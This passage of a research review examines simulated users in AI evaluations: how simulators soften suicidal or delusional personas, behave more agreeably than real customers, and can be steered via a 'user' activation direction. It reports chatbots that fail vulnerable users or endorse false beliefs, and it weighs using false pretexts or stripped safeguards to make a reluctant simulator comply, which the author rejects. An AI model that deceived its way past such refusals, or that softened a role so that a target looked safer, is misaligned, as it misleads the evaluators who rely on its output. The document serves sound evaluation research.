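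Their second check covered all 14,400 user messages after the opening phase in the conversations where the target had only basic instructions. They counted words from a published list of mental-health vocabulary and compared the two versions. In the final phase, terms for suicidal thoughts were slightly more common when the user was delusional. So the explicit warning signs were at least as strong in the conversations where OLMo and the other weak models failed to act.

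This is good evidence against uneven softening, and the check is easy to repeat. It doesn't rule out equal softening in both versions, because the comparison contains no real users. Running the same count separately for each target would also show whether one of them faced a milder user than the rest. Some difference is legitimate, since a kind reply may calm a real person too. Comparing the simulator's answers when the earlier turns are identical would separate that effect from softening by the simulator.

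### Three other ways to build a vulnerable user

Other projects have put more clinical material into the persona, but they differ a lot in how they check the result. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) and *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) both start from cognitive models, curated by clinical psychologists, that each summarise a patient's core beliefs and the associated feelings and habits. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 516 published psychotherapy cases and maps how each patient's thoughts, feelings, actions and bodily sensations trigger one another.

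| Project | Model that plays the user | Test conversations | Human involvement in checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Ten rounds with characters on Character.AI | Relies on earlier work with the same type of patient model |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Up to ten turns with eight models acting as counsellors | Annotators checked the judge's scores |
| Li and colleagues | A specially trained Qwen3-8B | Long conversations with three chatbots | 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the users |

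Qiu and colleagues measure harm by having the simulated patient fill in standard psychiatric questionnaires before and after the conversation. One is the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. The deterioration rate is the share of conversations in which the score rose by any amount. It averaged above 90% for delusion and between 34% and 45% for depression, depending on the characters' chat style.

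The same model plays the patient and reports how the patient feels, so softening would affect both the conversation and the measurement. GPT-4o might also report worse symptoms because it has settled into the role. To interpret a 90% deterioration rate, a reader needs to know how often the score rises after a harmless chat or with no chat. Many of the rises are also small. With one character, depression scores rose in every conversation, but by a clinically meaningful five points or more in only 29.2%.

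The first questionnaire also gives a severity score before the target has said anything, which the evaluator can compare with the persona. If a patient meant to be severely depressed reports mild symptoms, the simulator is softening the portrayal from the start. A correct score is weaker evidence that the simulator will stay in character, because a model can describe severe depression on a form and then chat cheerfully.

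Few clients remain too mild by the end of Lee and colleagues' method. If a conversation brings out no clear harm from the counsellor, a second prompt strengthens the client's signs of vulnerability, such as past failures or self-doubt, and the conversation runs again, up to five times. The eight targets failed this test in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases, with failure defined as harm rated at least 2 on a five-point scale.

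Those figures come from a search for the worst case, which is reasonable for a safety test, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary client would come to harm. After several rounds of strengthening, the client may also differ greatly from the profile that the clinicians approved. The annotators' agreement with the judge doesn't show whether this happened, because it concerns the counsellor's replies and not the client's.

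Li and colleagues train their simulator with a reward based on the patient's map. A second model reads the finished conversation, rebuilds the map, and scores how many links, such as "fear leads to avoiding travel", match the original. The score ignores strength, so a patient who feels a bit nervous about driving could earn the same credit as one who hasn't left the house for a month. The reward therefore doesn't directly protect against softening. Training began with 423 conversations in which another prompted model, Qwen3-30B, played the patient. If that model softened its patients, the new simulator may have learned to do so too.

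Their human check is the most thorough of the three. Each of the 30 participants wrote a profile for a condition they knew how to treat, then interviewed four different simulators playing that patient for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. They could compare each simulated patient with the one they had in mind, which is a good way to detect softening. SimAI scored highest for authenticity, at 4.60 out of 5. One participant praised a severely depressed patient's short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb".

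It did worse on two other ratings. It scored 3.87 for consistency with the role, against 4.47 for the best of the older simulators, and 3.63 for how much it challenged the counsellor, against 3.90. The challenge rating is the closest to a measure of softening, and the lower score may mean that SimAI's patients were somewhat too easy to deal with. With 30 raters, though, a gap that small could be chance.

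The participants were also conducting proper clinical interviews. A simulator that portrays a vulnerable user well in such an interview could still soften the portrayal or leave the role when a chatbot says something dangerous. SimAI's safety test, with 42 simulated users and three chatbots, put the simulator in that situation, but the clinicians based their ratings on the interviews rather than this test.

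### What to do about a reluctant simulator

Aquilina and colleagues' solution was to use an open-weight simulator, a model that anyone can download and run. A clinically trained co-author reviewed the open candidates and judged Qwen3.6-27B the most faithful to the personas. The downloaded model doesn't change, so next year's test can use the same simulator, whereas a provider can alter a hosted model's safety behaviour at any time. However, the evaluator has to pay for the hardware and validate the simulator. Open models also have safety training, and one that never breaks character may be softening the portrayal instead of refusing.

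The ethical objection is that a model that keeps playing the user after any harmful reply will write the same material for anyone. The transcripts also contain realistic talk about self-harm, so access to them should be restricted. Stripping the safeguards out of a model that can't play the role is very different from choosing one that already can, because it creates a more dangerous model that could outlast the test and spread beyond it.

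Explaining the purpose of the exercise takes less effort. The evaluator can truthfully state in the instructions that this is a safety evaluation, that the user is fictional, and what the simulator should leave out, such as details of methods. The instruction that Phan and colleagues print for PersuadeGym doesn't include the purpose of the conversation. It is unknown whether an explanation would have changed Opus 5's response. Even an honest explanation can fail, with good reason, because anyone could type the same words and developers can't let a claim of research decide what a model will write. If the model still refuses, the evaluator should accept the refusal and ask the developer about approved research access or use another simulator. Using a false pretext would be an attempt to get around the safeguard.

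Scripted turns prevent simulator refusals because clinicians write or approve every user message in advance. Every target also receives the same words. Aquilina and colleagues suggest a similar method, replaying fixed conversation histories, as a fairer way to compare different instructions to a target. But, as with OpenAI's replayed conversations, the user can't react to what the target says. If the target asks whether the user is alone tonight, the next scripted line follows regardless, which can make the user seem evasive or confused.

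A mixed design keeps some of the benefit. The simulator writes the build-up, and a scripted message delivers the one disclosure that the test depends on, so the simulator can't soften it. Scripts shouldn't copy the messages of real people in crisis without their consent. Scripts that recombine details from real cases also need care, because the 40 cases behind the delusion study include lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers.

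Trained people can play the user instead. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nicholls and others as an example of psychologists role-playing vulnerable users to test chatbots. A psychologist can respond to an unexpected reply without leaving the role, and knows how vulnerable patients tend to react to an offer of help. But psychologists are still acting, and they too may soften the portrayal or play textbook cases.

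The cost is high but not prohibitive. The 4,200 conversations in the delusion study contain 67,200 user messages, or 1,120 hours of work at one minute per message. Li and colleagues paid their participants $28 an hour. At that rate, one round would cost about $31,000, and experienced clinicians would probably charge more. The strain on people who spend those hours speaking as someone suicidal, described in the first section, is a more serious objection. They need support, limits on their hours, and the right to decline a persona.

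A small human sample may be the best use of that money. Two or three clinicians could play 30 of the personas against one or two targets. Raters who don't know which users are human could then score the distress in every conversation and the user's response to each offer of help. If the simulated users show milder distress or accept help sooner than the clinicians do in the same roles, the difference gives the evaluator a direct estimate of the softening. SimAI's safety test found the same kinds of failure that expert role-play had found, but Li and colleagues leave a direct comparison of the two to future work.

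## Measuring how far simulated users are more agreeable than people

The best measurements of simulators' agreeableness come from customer service, where people and models can play the same customer, such as one who wants to return an air purifier, with the same agent. Researchers can't make this comparison for a suicidal crisis, because they can't ask a hundred real people to have the same one.

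### The same tasks with people and with models

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once, producing 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in the results come from the users.

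The researchers compared the users' messages on four dimensions, using word lists and search patterns.

| Dimension | What the software counted |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Message length, very short messages, polite words, bare replies such as "ok", dashes, repeated phrases, lines that belong to a service agent |
| Information pattern | Share of the user's words in the first two messages, details such as order numbers, length of messages and of the opening one |
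| Clarification | Expressions of doubt or certainty, pushback such as "are you sure?", requests to explain, requests for information |
| Error reaction | Emotional words, accusations, changes of strategy such as "let's try..." |

For each measure, they turned the simulator's value $s$ and the human value $h$ into a Dice score:

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(s, h)}{s + h}$$

Equal values give 100. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns and people used them in 15.3%, so its score for politeness is

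$$100 \times \frac{2 \times 15.3}{49.0 + 15.3} = 47.6$$

The score doesn't show the direction of the difference. A simulator that was polite in only 4.8% of its turns would also score about 47.6, even though it would be much less polite than people. An evaluator has to look at the raw rates to find out whether a simulator is too agreeable.

The User-Sim Index combines the four dimensions with two measures of results:

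$$\mathrm{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\mathrm{ECE}) + 100(1-\mathrm{MAE})\big)$$

Each $D$ is the average Dice score for one dimension. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people across five levels of task difficulty. MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average gap between the model's and people's survey ratings of the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

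The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The gap was widest in communication style, where people scored 87.4 and no simulator scored above 60.8.

Newer or stronger models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Five of the simulators ranked in nearly the same order when the researchers ran them with a different agent, though no people repeated the tasks with that agent.

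### Politeness, detail and reactions to mistakes

GPT-4o's raw rates show what these scores mean in practice. The last column applies the Dice formula to the published rates.

| Share of user turns | GPT-4o (%) | People (%) | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0 | 29.0 | 6.7 |
| Contains polite words | 49.0 | 15.3 | 47.6 |
| Changes strategy | 19.1 | 8.4 | 61.1 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6 | 7.3 | 66.7 |

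In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

Simulators also tend to volunteer details early. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. This makes it easier for the agent to find out what the customer wants.

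In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person playing the customer replied "No" and then repeated "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played the same customer, the agent pointed out that the reservation was for a different trip. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

The evidence on reactions to mistakes is weaker than the example suggests. The software counted changes of strategy in all user turns, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. It also looked for words like "instead", which appear in ordinary requests for an exchange. The direction of the difference between simulated users and people also varies. On the 50-task subset, GPT-5-mini changed strategy in 8% of its turns, compared with 12% for people.

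The difference in style is better established. A separate classifier, which doesn't rely on word lists, rated 70% of the simulator's turns as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

### How much easier the test becomes

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It completed more tasks with most general-purpose models playing the user than with people, but fewer with the four models trained to play users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode", in which the customer supplies all the information and stays patient when the agent makes mistakes.

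That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't vary agreeableness on its own. Simulators also follow the task description more precisely than people do, which probably accounts for some of the 14-point gap. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. The user was the main cause of 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Even a friendly person who misreads the instructions and asks for the wrong lamp will make the agent fail the database check.

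*ARGUS* (2026), a framework for controlling simulated users, reports that with ordinary simulators, between 48.1% and 60.6% of the agent's successes came from conversations in which the simulator had broken its behavioural rules. Many of these simulators revealed key information too soon or accepted any compromise when the agent struggled. The agent might still have succeeded if the simulator had followed its rules, so these percentages don't measure how many successes depended on the rule-breaking.

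Simulators can also rate the agent too highly. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 complete the same survey as the participants. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three options, and its score for willingness to use the agent again was 0.83 points higher on a five-option scale. But it rated task success 0.15 points lower. An evaluator who uses one model as both simulator and judge could get an easier conversation and a higher rating of it.

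The database check isn't a substitute for people's ratings. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. Some may have been wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may believe an agent that claims to have finished. Participants also judged a third of the conversations that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Paid participants are also an imperfect stand-in for customers because they have no money at stake and little reason to get angry about a fictional lamp. The researchers used GPT-5 to filter out conversations with poor role-playing or careless survey answers, which may have removed some of the least cooperative people. Both suggest that real customers are harder to deal with than the participants, so the study may understate the gap.

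### When simulation makes a task look harder

Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent did better with people than with simulators on the hardest tasks, which seems to contradict the "easy mode" finding. Their human study used 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose the tasks by running each one five times with GPT-4o also playing the user, then picking three at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50% by design, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

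The averages differ by less than five points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. Simulation was 30.8 points too pessimistic at the 0% level, the hardest, and 21 points too optimistic at the 60% level, so the errors partly cancel in the average. If all six levels count equally, the published figures imply that nearly all the error at the five easier levels was in the optimistic direction.

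The way the researchers chose the hardest tasks probably explains part of the exception. If a simulated rate of 0% is wrong, it is too low. If the agent would complete a task in 30% of simulated runs, it still has a $0.7^5$, or 17%, chance of failing all five, which would put the task in the 0% group. If the researchers had run the tasks in that group again with the same simulator, the agent would probably have completed some of them. For the same reason, tasks with five successes out of five will tend to look easier than they are.

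The researchers reran the tasks with an instruction to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. They attribute this to the prompt, but they didn't run the original prompt a second time, so it's hard to know how many would have moved by chance. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by setting each task's difficulty from the agent's average success across all the simulators.

Simulated users probably also make some tasks harder. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent left out or misreported required information in 31.4% of simulated conversations, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% across the human groups. Simulators seem to make tests easier on average, but evaluators shouldn't treat a simulated score as an upper limit for every task. Scores also depend on which simulator is used, as the nine-point gap between two Claude models in the first section shows.

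How far simulation flatters the agent depends on who the real users are. The researchers compared speakers of Standard American English with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety spoken by many Black Americans, and with participants in three other countries. These are the results for people aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Agent's success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
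|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0 | 18.9 |

The simulated average was 50%. This was close to the real average for speakers of Standard American English of all ages, which was 50.6%, but more than ten points above the 39.4% for AAVE speakers. Every group had the same tasks, so how the researchers chose them can't explain these differences. The gap for AAVE speakers remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE, so they couldn't separate dialect from other differences between the two groups.

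The differences in success between countries weren't statistically significant. The Indian participants' success rate was fairly close to the simulated one, but the simulator's calibration error for them was the same as for the young AAVE speakers. A similar average success rate therefore isn't enough, because this simulator would give a company poor guidance on which tasks will fail for its Indian customers.

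### Customers who decide not to buy

In both studies, the researchers gave participants a goal. A real customer may lose interest halfway through, but a role-player with an assigned goal has little reason to. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied customers with a real decision to make. The data came from a Chinese matchmaking service, where an AI sales agent talked to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

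Chen stopped each of 374 conversations, about half of them with buyers, at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's messages. The simulator received the parent's profile and the real conversation up to that point, then wrote the next message. A language model rated this message and the parent's real one on a five-step scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). The bias is the simulated step minus the real step, so a positive number means that the simulated message showed more interest than the real one.

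The average bias was +0.09 for people who later paid and +0.40 for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of the sampled messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones, and considered buying in 21.9%, compared with 40.1%. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulator wrote "How much?"

Simulated customers were especially likely to show too much interest after a sales pitch. Real customers considered buying in 45.3% of their replies to a pitch, and simulated ones in 75.2%. After a neutral question, the two rates were almost the same. A sales agent tested with this simulator would therefore appear to gain more from pitching than it would with real customers.

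Chen then told the simulator that real parents aren't always interested, and that it could stall, be impatient, change the subject or not answer. This made it more reluctant when playing both buyers and non-buyers, and the overall bias fell from +0.24 to −0.04. The near-zero average hid a bias of +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. The difference between the two groups barely changed, from 0.304 to 0.285. Chen concludes that the instruction made the simulator act uninterested but didn't help it tell which customers should lose interest.

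However, even a perfect simulator would show some difference between buyers and non-buyers. Two parents might have identical conversations up to the point where one pays and the other gives up. The simulator is given the same history for both, so it has no basis for making one keener than the other. It will therefore seem too keen compared with the parent who gives up and too reluctant compared with the one who pays. A difference of zero, which Chen treats as the mark of a perfect simulator, would be possible only if the history showed who was going to buy.

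The instructed simulator shows this pattern, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen concludes. Buyers are also overrepresented in the sample. About 72% of customers in the full data didn't buy, and weighting the sample to match would reduce the average bias from about +0.31 to +0.02. Researchers could test how much of the remaining difference is a real failure by asking people to predict the next message from the same histories. If their predictions showed a similar difference between buyers and non-buyers, the simulator wouldn't be at fault.

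The stronger evidence that simulated customers don't disengage as real ones do is the original simulator's overall bias and its response to sales pitches, neither of which depends on knowing the outcome. The overall bias also appeared with a simulator from another model family. But no human checked the stage labels, and the setting is unusual, since the customers were parents buying a matchmaking service for their children. The method also samples only moments when the real customer replied, so it can show that simulated customers sound too interested, but not how often they keep talking after a real customer would have gone silent.

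### Sycophancy and false beliefs

Outside customer service, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the real users in about 1,000 chatbot conversations across 16 domains, including mental health, job applications and songwriting. The real users were pursuing their own goals, not playing a role. Simulated users gave much more positive feedback, expressed joy more often and revealed more about themselves. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. Liu and colleagues infer that chatbots may look better in simulation, but they did not measure how the users' behaviour affected chatbot scores.

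Agreeableness could matter even more in a test for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In a typical test, the user makes a false claim, the target corrects it, and the user insists. If the simulator instead accepts the correction with "Oh, I didn't know that, thanks!", the target passes without facing any pressure. This would make targets look less sycophantic than they are.

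In a test of whether a chatbot reinforces a user's false beliefs, a simulator's agreeableness could bias the results in either direction. A simulator that accepts the first correction gives up the belief too easily and makes the target look safe. If the target endorses the belief, an agreeable simulator may respond enthusiastically and draw the target into further endorsement, which would make the target look worse. Agreeableness could therefore exaggerate the differences between targets. This is an inference from how the tests work, as none of these studies measured the effect on a target's sycophancy or safety score.

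*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) suggests that the reasoning doesn't hold for every simulator. Huang collected real conversations in which a chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief, then had a simulator, GPT-6 Luna, write the user's next message from the same history. Language models judged whether the chatbot's position was correct and whether the user pushed back.

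| What the chatbot did | Real users who pushed back (%) | Simulated users who pushed back (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Endorsed a correct belief | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Endorsed an incorrect belief | 12.2 | 58.1 |

Correct challenges matter most for sycophancy. The simulator made them about as often as real users did, so it wasn't too agreeable, at least in its first reply. This result doesn't show whether it would keep insisting for another five turns. The simulator mostly objected when the chatbot was wrong, which Huang likens to an expert checking facts.

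That habit is a bigger problem for tests of false beliefs. When the chatbot endorsed an incorrect belief, the simulated user disputed it in more than half of cases, even though the belief was supposed to be the user's own. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulator explained what was wrong with it. The target may therefore get a correction that a real user wouldn't have given, which could end a harmful exchange before it develops. The target would then look safer than it is because the simulator was too knowledgeable, rather than too agreeable.

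The correctness labels came from a model in the same family as the simulator, and a second model agreed with them only moderately (kappa 0.52). These simulators also had no persona with a false belief, unlike the delusional users in the study by Aquilina and colleagues. An explicit instruction may help. When Huang told the simulator to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, the rate at which it disputed endorsed false beliefs fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, which was still far higher than the rate for real users.

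Other simulators behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, roughly twice as often as real users in each case. Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less often than real users in both cases, but chance may explain that difference because there were only about 100 conversations of each kind. Evaluators can't assume that a new simulator will be too agreeable or have the same bias as the last one.

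Planning the pressure in advance can make a sycophancy test depend less on how agreeable the simulator is. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026), a sycophancy benchmark, gives the simulator a plan for each of its five messages, with arguments or pressure to use. The simulator chooses the wording and reacts to the target's replies. Before the researchers accept a scenario, another model checks in a trial conversation that the simulated user sounds human and applies all the planned pressure.

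This makes the simulated user less likely to give in early, but its persistence now comes from the plan. The results can show whether a target withstands that much pressure, but not how often ordinary users would apply it. The simulator could still give in with some targets, so it's worth counting, for each target, how often the user holds on to the false claim after a correction.

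## Why simulators sound like assistants, and what prompts and steering can change

The usual explanation for these habits is that a persona prompt has to override post-training, which made the assistant role the model's default. The model falls back on that role in everything the prompt doesn't cover. If this is right, better prompts should help only partly, and weakening the assistant role inside the model should help more. Researchers have tried both, with mixed results.

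### Evidence for a default role

Naous and colleagues gave their prompted simulators detailed instructions to spread the request over several turns, avoid long messages and make an occasional typo. They ran the opening messages through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. On average, it rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human. The averages for the four prompted assistants were between 0% and 3%, so the instructions did little to hide the assistant's style.

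A second comparison tests the effect of post-training more directly. Naous and colleagues trained user language models (models that learn to write the human side of a conversation) from two starting points, a base model and its assistant version. The models that started from the base model predicted real users' messages better at both sizes tested, so a million training examples had not fully undone the effect of post-training.

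Another result in the same paper fits this explanation less well. Before any training on user messages, the assistant versions predicted conversations better than the base models. On real ChatGPT conversations, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity (prediction error, so lower is better) of 21.4 as an assistant and 48.1 as a base model. The assistant version had probably learned what a chat looks like, which the base model hadn't. Post-training therefore seems to teach a model about conversations while also biasing it toward the assistant's role.

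### Extracting a "user" direction

Jeong and colleagues looked for the default role inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Some traits correspond to directions in this space of numbers, and adding such a direction to the activations while the model writes can strengthen the trait. This is called steering. The team built a direction that separates the user's role from the assistant's:

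1. They sampled 720 real chatbot conversations, 30 from each of 24 types, such as programming or creative writing.
2. Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model, wrote a one-paragraph reflection on each conversation from the user's perspective and another from the assistant's. It repeated this with three wordings of the instruction.
3. GPT-5 Mini checked each reflection, and the team discarded those that didn't represent the assigned role.
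4. For each remaining pair, the team took the activations at the first token of the two reflections and subtracted the assistant's from the user's. They then averaged the differences.

Let $h_\ell(d, \text{user})$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ for the user's reflection on conversation $d$, and let $D$ be the set of conversations. The user role vector is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \big(h_\ell(d, \text{user}) - h_\ell(d, \text{assistant})\big)$$

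Both reflections are about the same conversation, so the subtraction removes most of what belongs to the topic. To steer the model, the researchers add the vector to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at each token $t$:

$$\tilde{h}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\ell,t} \rVert\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

The double bars mean the length of a vector. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the added vector is 30% as long as the activation. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model towards the assistant.

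### What steering changes

In the first test, the model wrote an opening request for each of 100 goals, with no instruction to act as a user. GPT-5 Mini rated the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how little they revealed at once. Steering away from the assistant at layer 11 raised the average from 1.51 to 3.76 at the strongest setting, while steering towards the assistant lowered it to 1.05. For the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture, the model steered away from the assistant wrote "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture" and asked for guidance. When steered towards the assistant, it wrote a long paragraph about checking the hardware against the diagram and tightening the fasteners.

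Thirty human raters saw the same trend in a separate sample, with scores rising from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 with it. The gain in informality is less certain because GPT-5 Mini scored informality at 3.66 in the main test but 1.50 in the sample that people rated, where the human score was 3.32. Stronger steering also made the model copy more of the goal's wording, raising the overlap score from 0.30 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 0.63 at $\alpha = 0.3$. Repeating the goal in one short sentence scores well for brevity, but Naous and colleagues count this kind of overlap against a simulator.

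The second test measured how well the model predicted disengagement. The researchers took 735 real eight-turn conversations and had the model predict after every chatbot reply whether the user would continue or leave. Steering raised the share of conversations with a predicted exit from 48% to 67%, but nearly all of those exits came too early, because every real user in the sample had stayed for all eight turns. The model predicted the exact turn in at most 5.9% of cases, and at the strongest steering setting it predicted that about 15% of users would leave after the first reply. Gemini 3 Flash got the turn right in 10.7% of cases without steering.

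Steering also did little to make exits depend on what had gone wrong. Predicted exits rose from 27% to 56% in conversations that ended because the user was satisfied, and from 52% to 69% in those that ended after a chatbot failure. The gap between the two therefore shrank from 25 to 13 percentage points.

For the multi-turn test, the researchers used SimulatorArena, a benchmark in which the simulator plays a struggling maths student and a judge compares the result with a real student's conversation. Overall similarity rose from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. All of the gain came from writing style, while the score for how the student interacts stayed at 3.13. A count of four typical behaviours shows why:

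| Share of student messages with | Real students (%) | Unsteered (%) | Steered, $\alpha = 0.3$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7 | 39.4 | 57.2 |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5 | 3.6 | 18.9 |
| A mistake | 9.7 | 12.7 | 24.7 |
| A clarifying question | 37.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 |

Jeong and colleagues report that steered simulators exaggerate these behaviours by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real students, but about 7 of those points were present before steering. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel out in this average, because steering nearly fixed the shortage of misunderstandings while making doubt and mistakes far too common. If shortfalls and excesses both count as errors, the average gap grew only from about 16 to 19 points.

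Describing the individual student in the prompt helped much more than steering. Adding a profile of the student's writing, behaviour and knowledge raised similarity from 2.57 to 3.43. This comparison favours prompting, though, because the profile came from the same conversation that the judge used as the reference, and an evaluator who invents a new user has no such conversation to draw on.

Adding strong steering to a profile made the simulator worse. With a writing-style profile, similarity fell from 3.49 to 3.20, and a judge found the student's assigned traits harder to recognise. Steering with a single user direction seems to make every persona more like the same generic user, which is a serious drawback when a test needs a particular angry or frightened person.

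Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so evaluators can't use it on commercial models available only through a provider's service. The safe steering strength differs between models too. Another open model, Granite 3.3 8B, got stuck repeating tokens in 13% of outputs at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 91% at $\alpha = 0.4$.

### How much of this is cause

The effect on style is causal, because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and its messages became more or less user-like depending on the direction and strength of the change. The reflections they published are all polished prose, so the model can't simply have picked up short, casual writing from them. In smaller tests on Granite and Llama 3.1 8B, steering also made messages more user-like, though at different layers.

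The study doesn't compare a model before and after post-training, so none of this shows that post-training created the assistant default. Running the same procedure on Qwen's base model would test this directly.

The link between the user direction and assistant traits is a correlation. Jeong and colleagues extracted directions for 20 traits typical of assistants and measured the angle between each one and the user direction. Most pointed away from the user direction, most strongly "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative", but the similarities were modest. "Patient" and "explicit" pointed towards it, which is odd because the user direction is supposed to represent people who leave things out and lose patience, although the researchers consider these two traits neutral between the two roles.

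An unsteered simulator's activations are also weak evidence of its fidelity. Across 3,150 tutoring conversations, those with activations further along the user direction tended to resemble the real ones more closely (a correlation of 0.43, or 0.31 after accounting for message length). For interaction style alone, the correlation was 0.20.

In a separate set of long conversations, the signal weakened over the turns with all four simulator prompts. This fits the gradual loss of role described earlier. But real users' messages may also change over a long chat, so an evaluator would need to measure them the same way before attributing the weakening to the simulator.

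### Why a better prompt may not fix it

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix a simulator using what they had learned from their human participants. They instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. They then had it repeat 50 of the airline and retail tasks.

| Measure | People (%) | Default prompt (%) | Persona prompt (%) |
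|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with polite words | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Words in the first two messages | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Turns with a dash | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Turns with emotional words | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Turns that change strategy | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The simulator became less polite and withheld more, as instructed. But it expressed too much uncertainty, and it used fewer emotional words even though the prompt called for frustration. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

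The fall in the index is less decisive than it looks. Over 90% of it comes from two of the six components, calibration and reactions to errors. The measure of reactions depends on rare words, so a drop in emotional words from 1.3% of turns to 0.7% lowers its Dice score from 100 to 70. Calibration doesn't depend on rare words, but 50 tasks over five levels of difficulty leave only about ten per level. Zhou and colleagues call the experiment small and say it doesn't rule out closing the gap by prompting. It does show that an evaluator has to measure the whole set of behaviours again after changing a prompt. Chen's instruction to the simulated parents in the last section had a similar side effect, making the buyers too reluctant.

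Figures from *Controllable User Simulation* also suggest that a prompt mainly corrects the behavior it mentions. Real conversations in its data averaged 4.31 turns, while a simulator prompted with a persona and a goal averaged 7.85. A prompt describing a whole scenario produced 8.62 turns, and adding a length constraint reduced this to 4.45. The messages still averaged 92 words, compared with 113 for real users. These simulated users wrote too little per message, the opposite of the usual complaint, so a standard instruction to "be brief" would have made them less realistic.

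### Directives that turn into caricature

Test designers often write a mood into the persona. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that models exaggerate such directives and act them out in very different ways, a behavior they call directive amplification. Given a customer described as "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 514 characters without directives in the task descriptions and 1,218 with them, and the share with frustrated words rose from 2.1% to 16.7%. Two evaluators who use the same persona with different simulators may therefore be testing against very different users.

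The team also measured how directives affect scores on τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Removing the directives raised the agent's average success on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4% across six simulators, but made almost no difference on airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the directives add artificial difficulty. However, the largest gain, from 60.5% to 77.2%, came with GPT-4o as the simulator, which had barely overacted, so theatrical behaviour can't explain that gain. Some of the difficulty may be legitimate, since real customers can be stubborn or secretive, and the study had no people playing customers for comparison.

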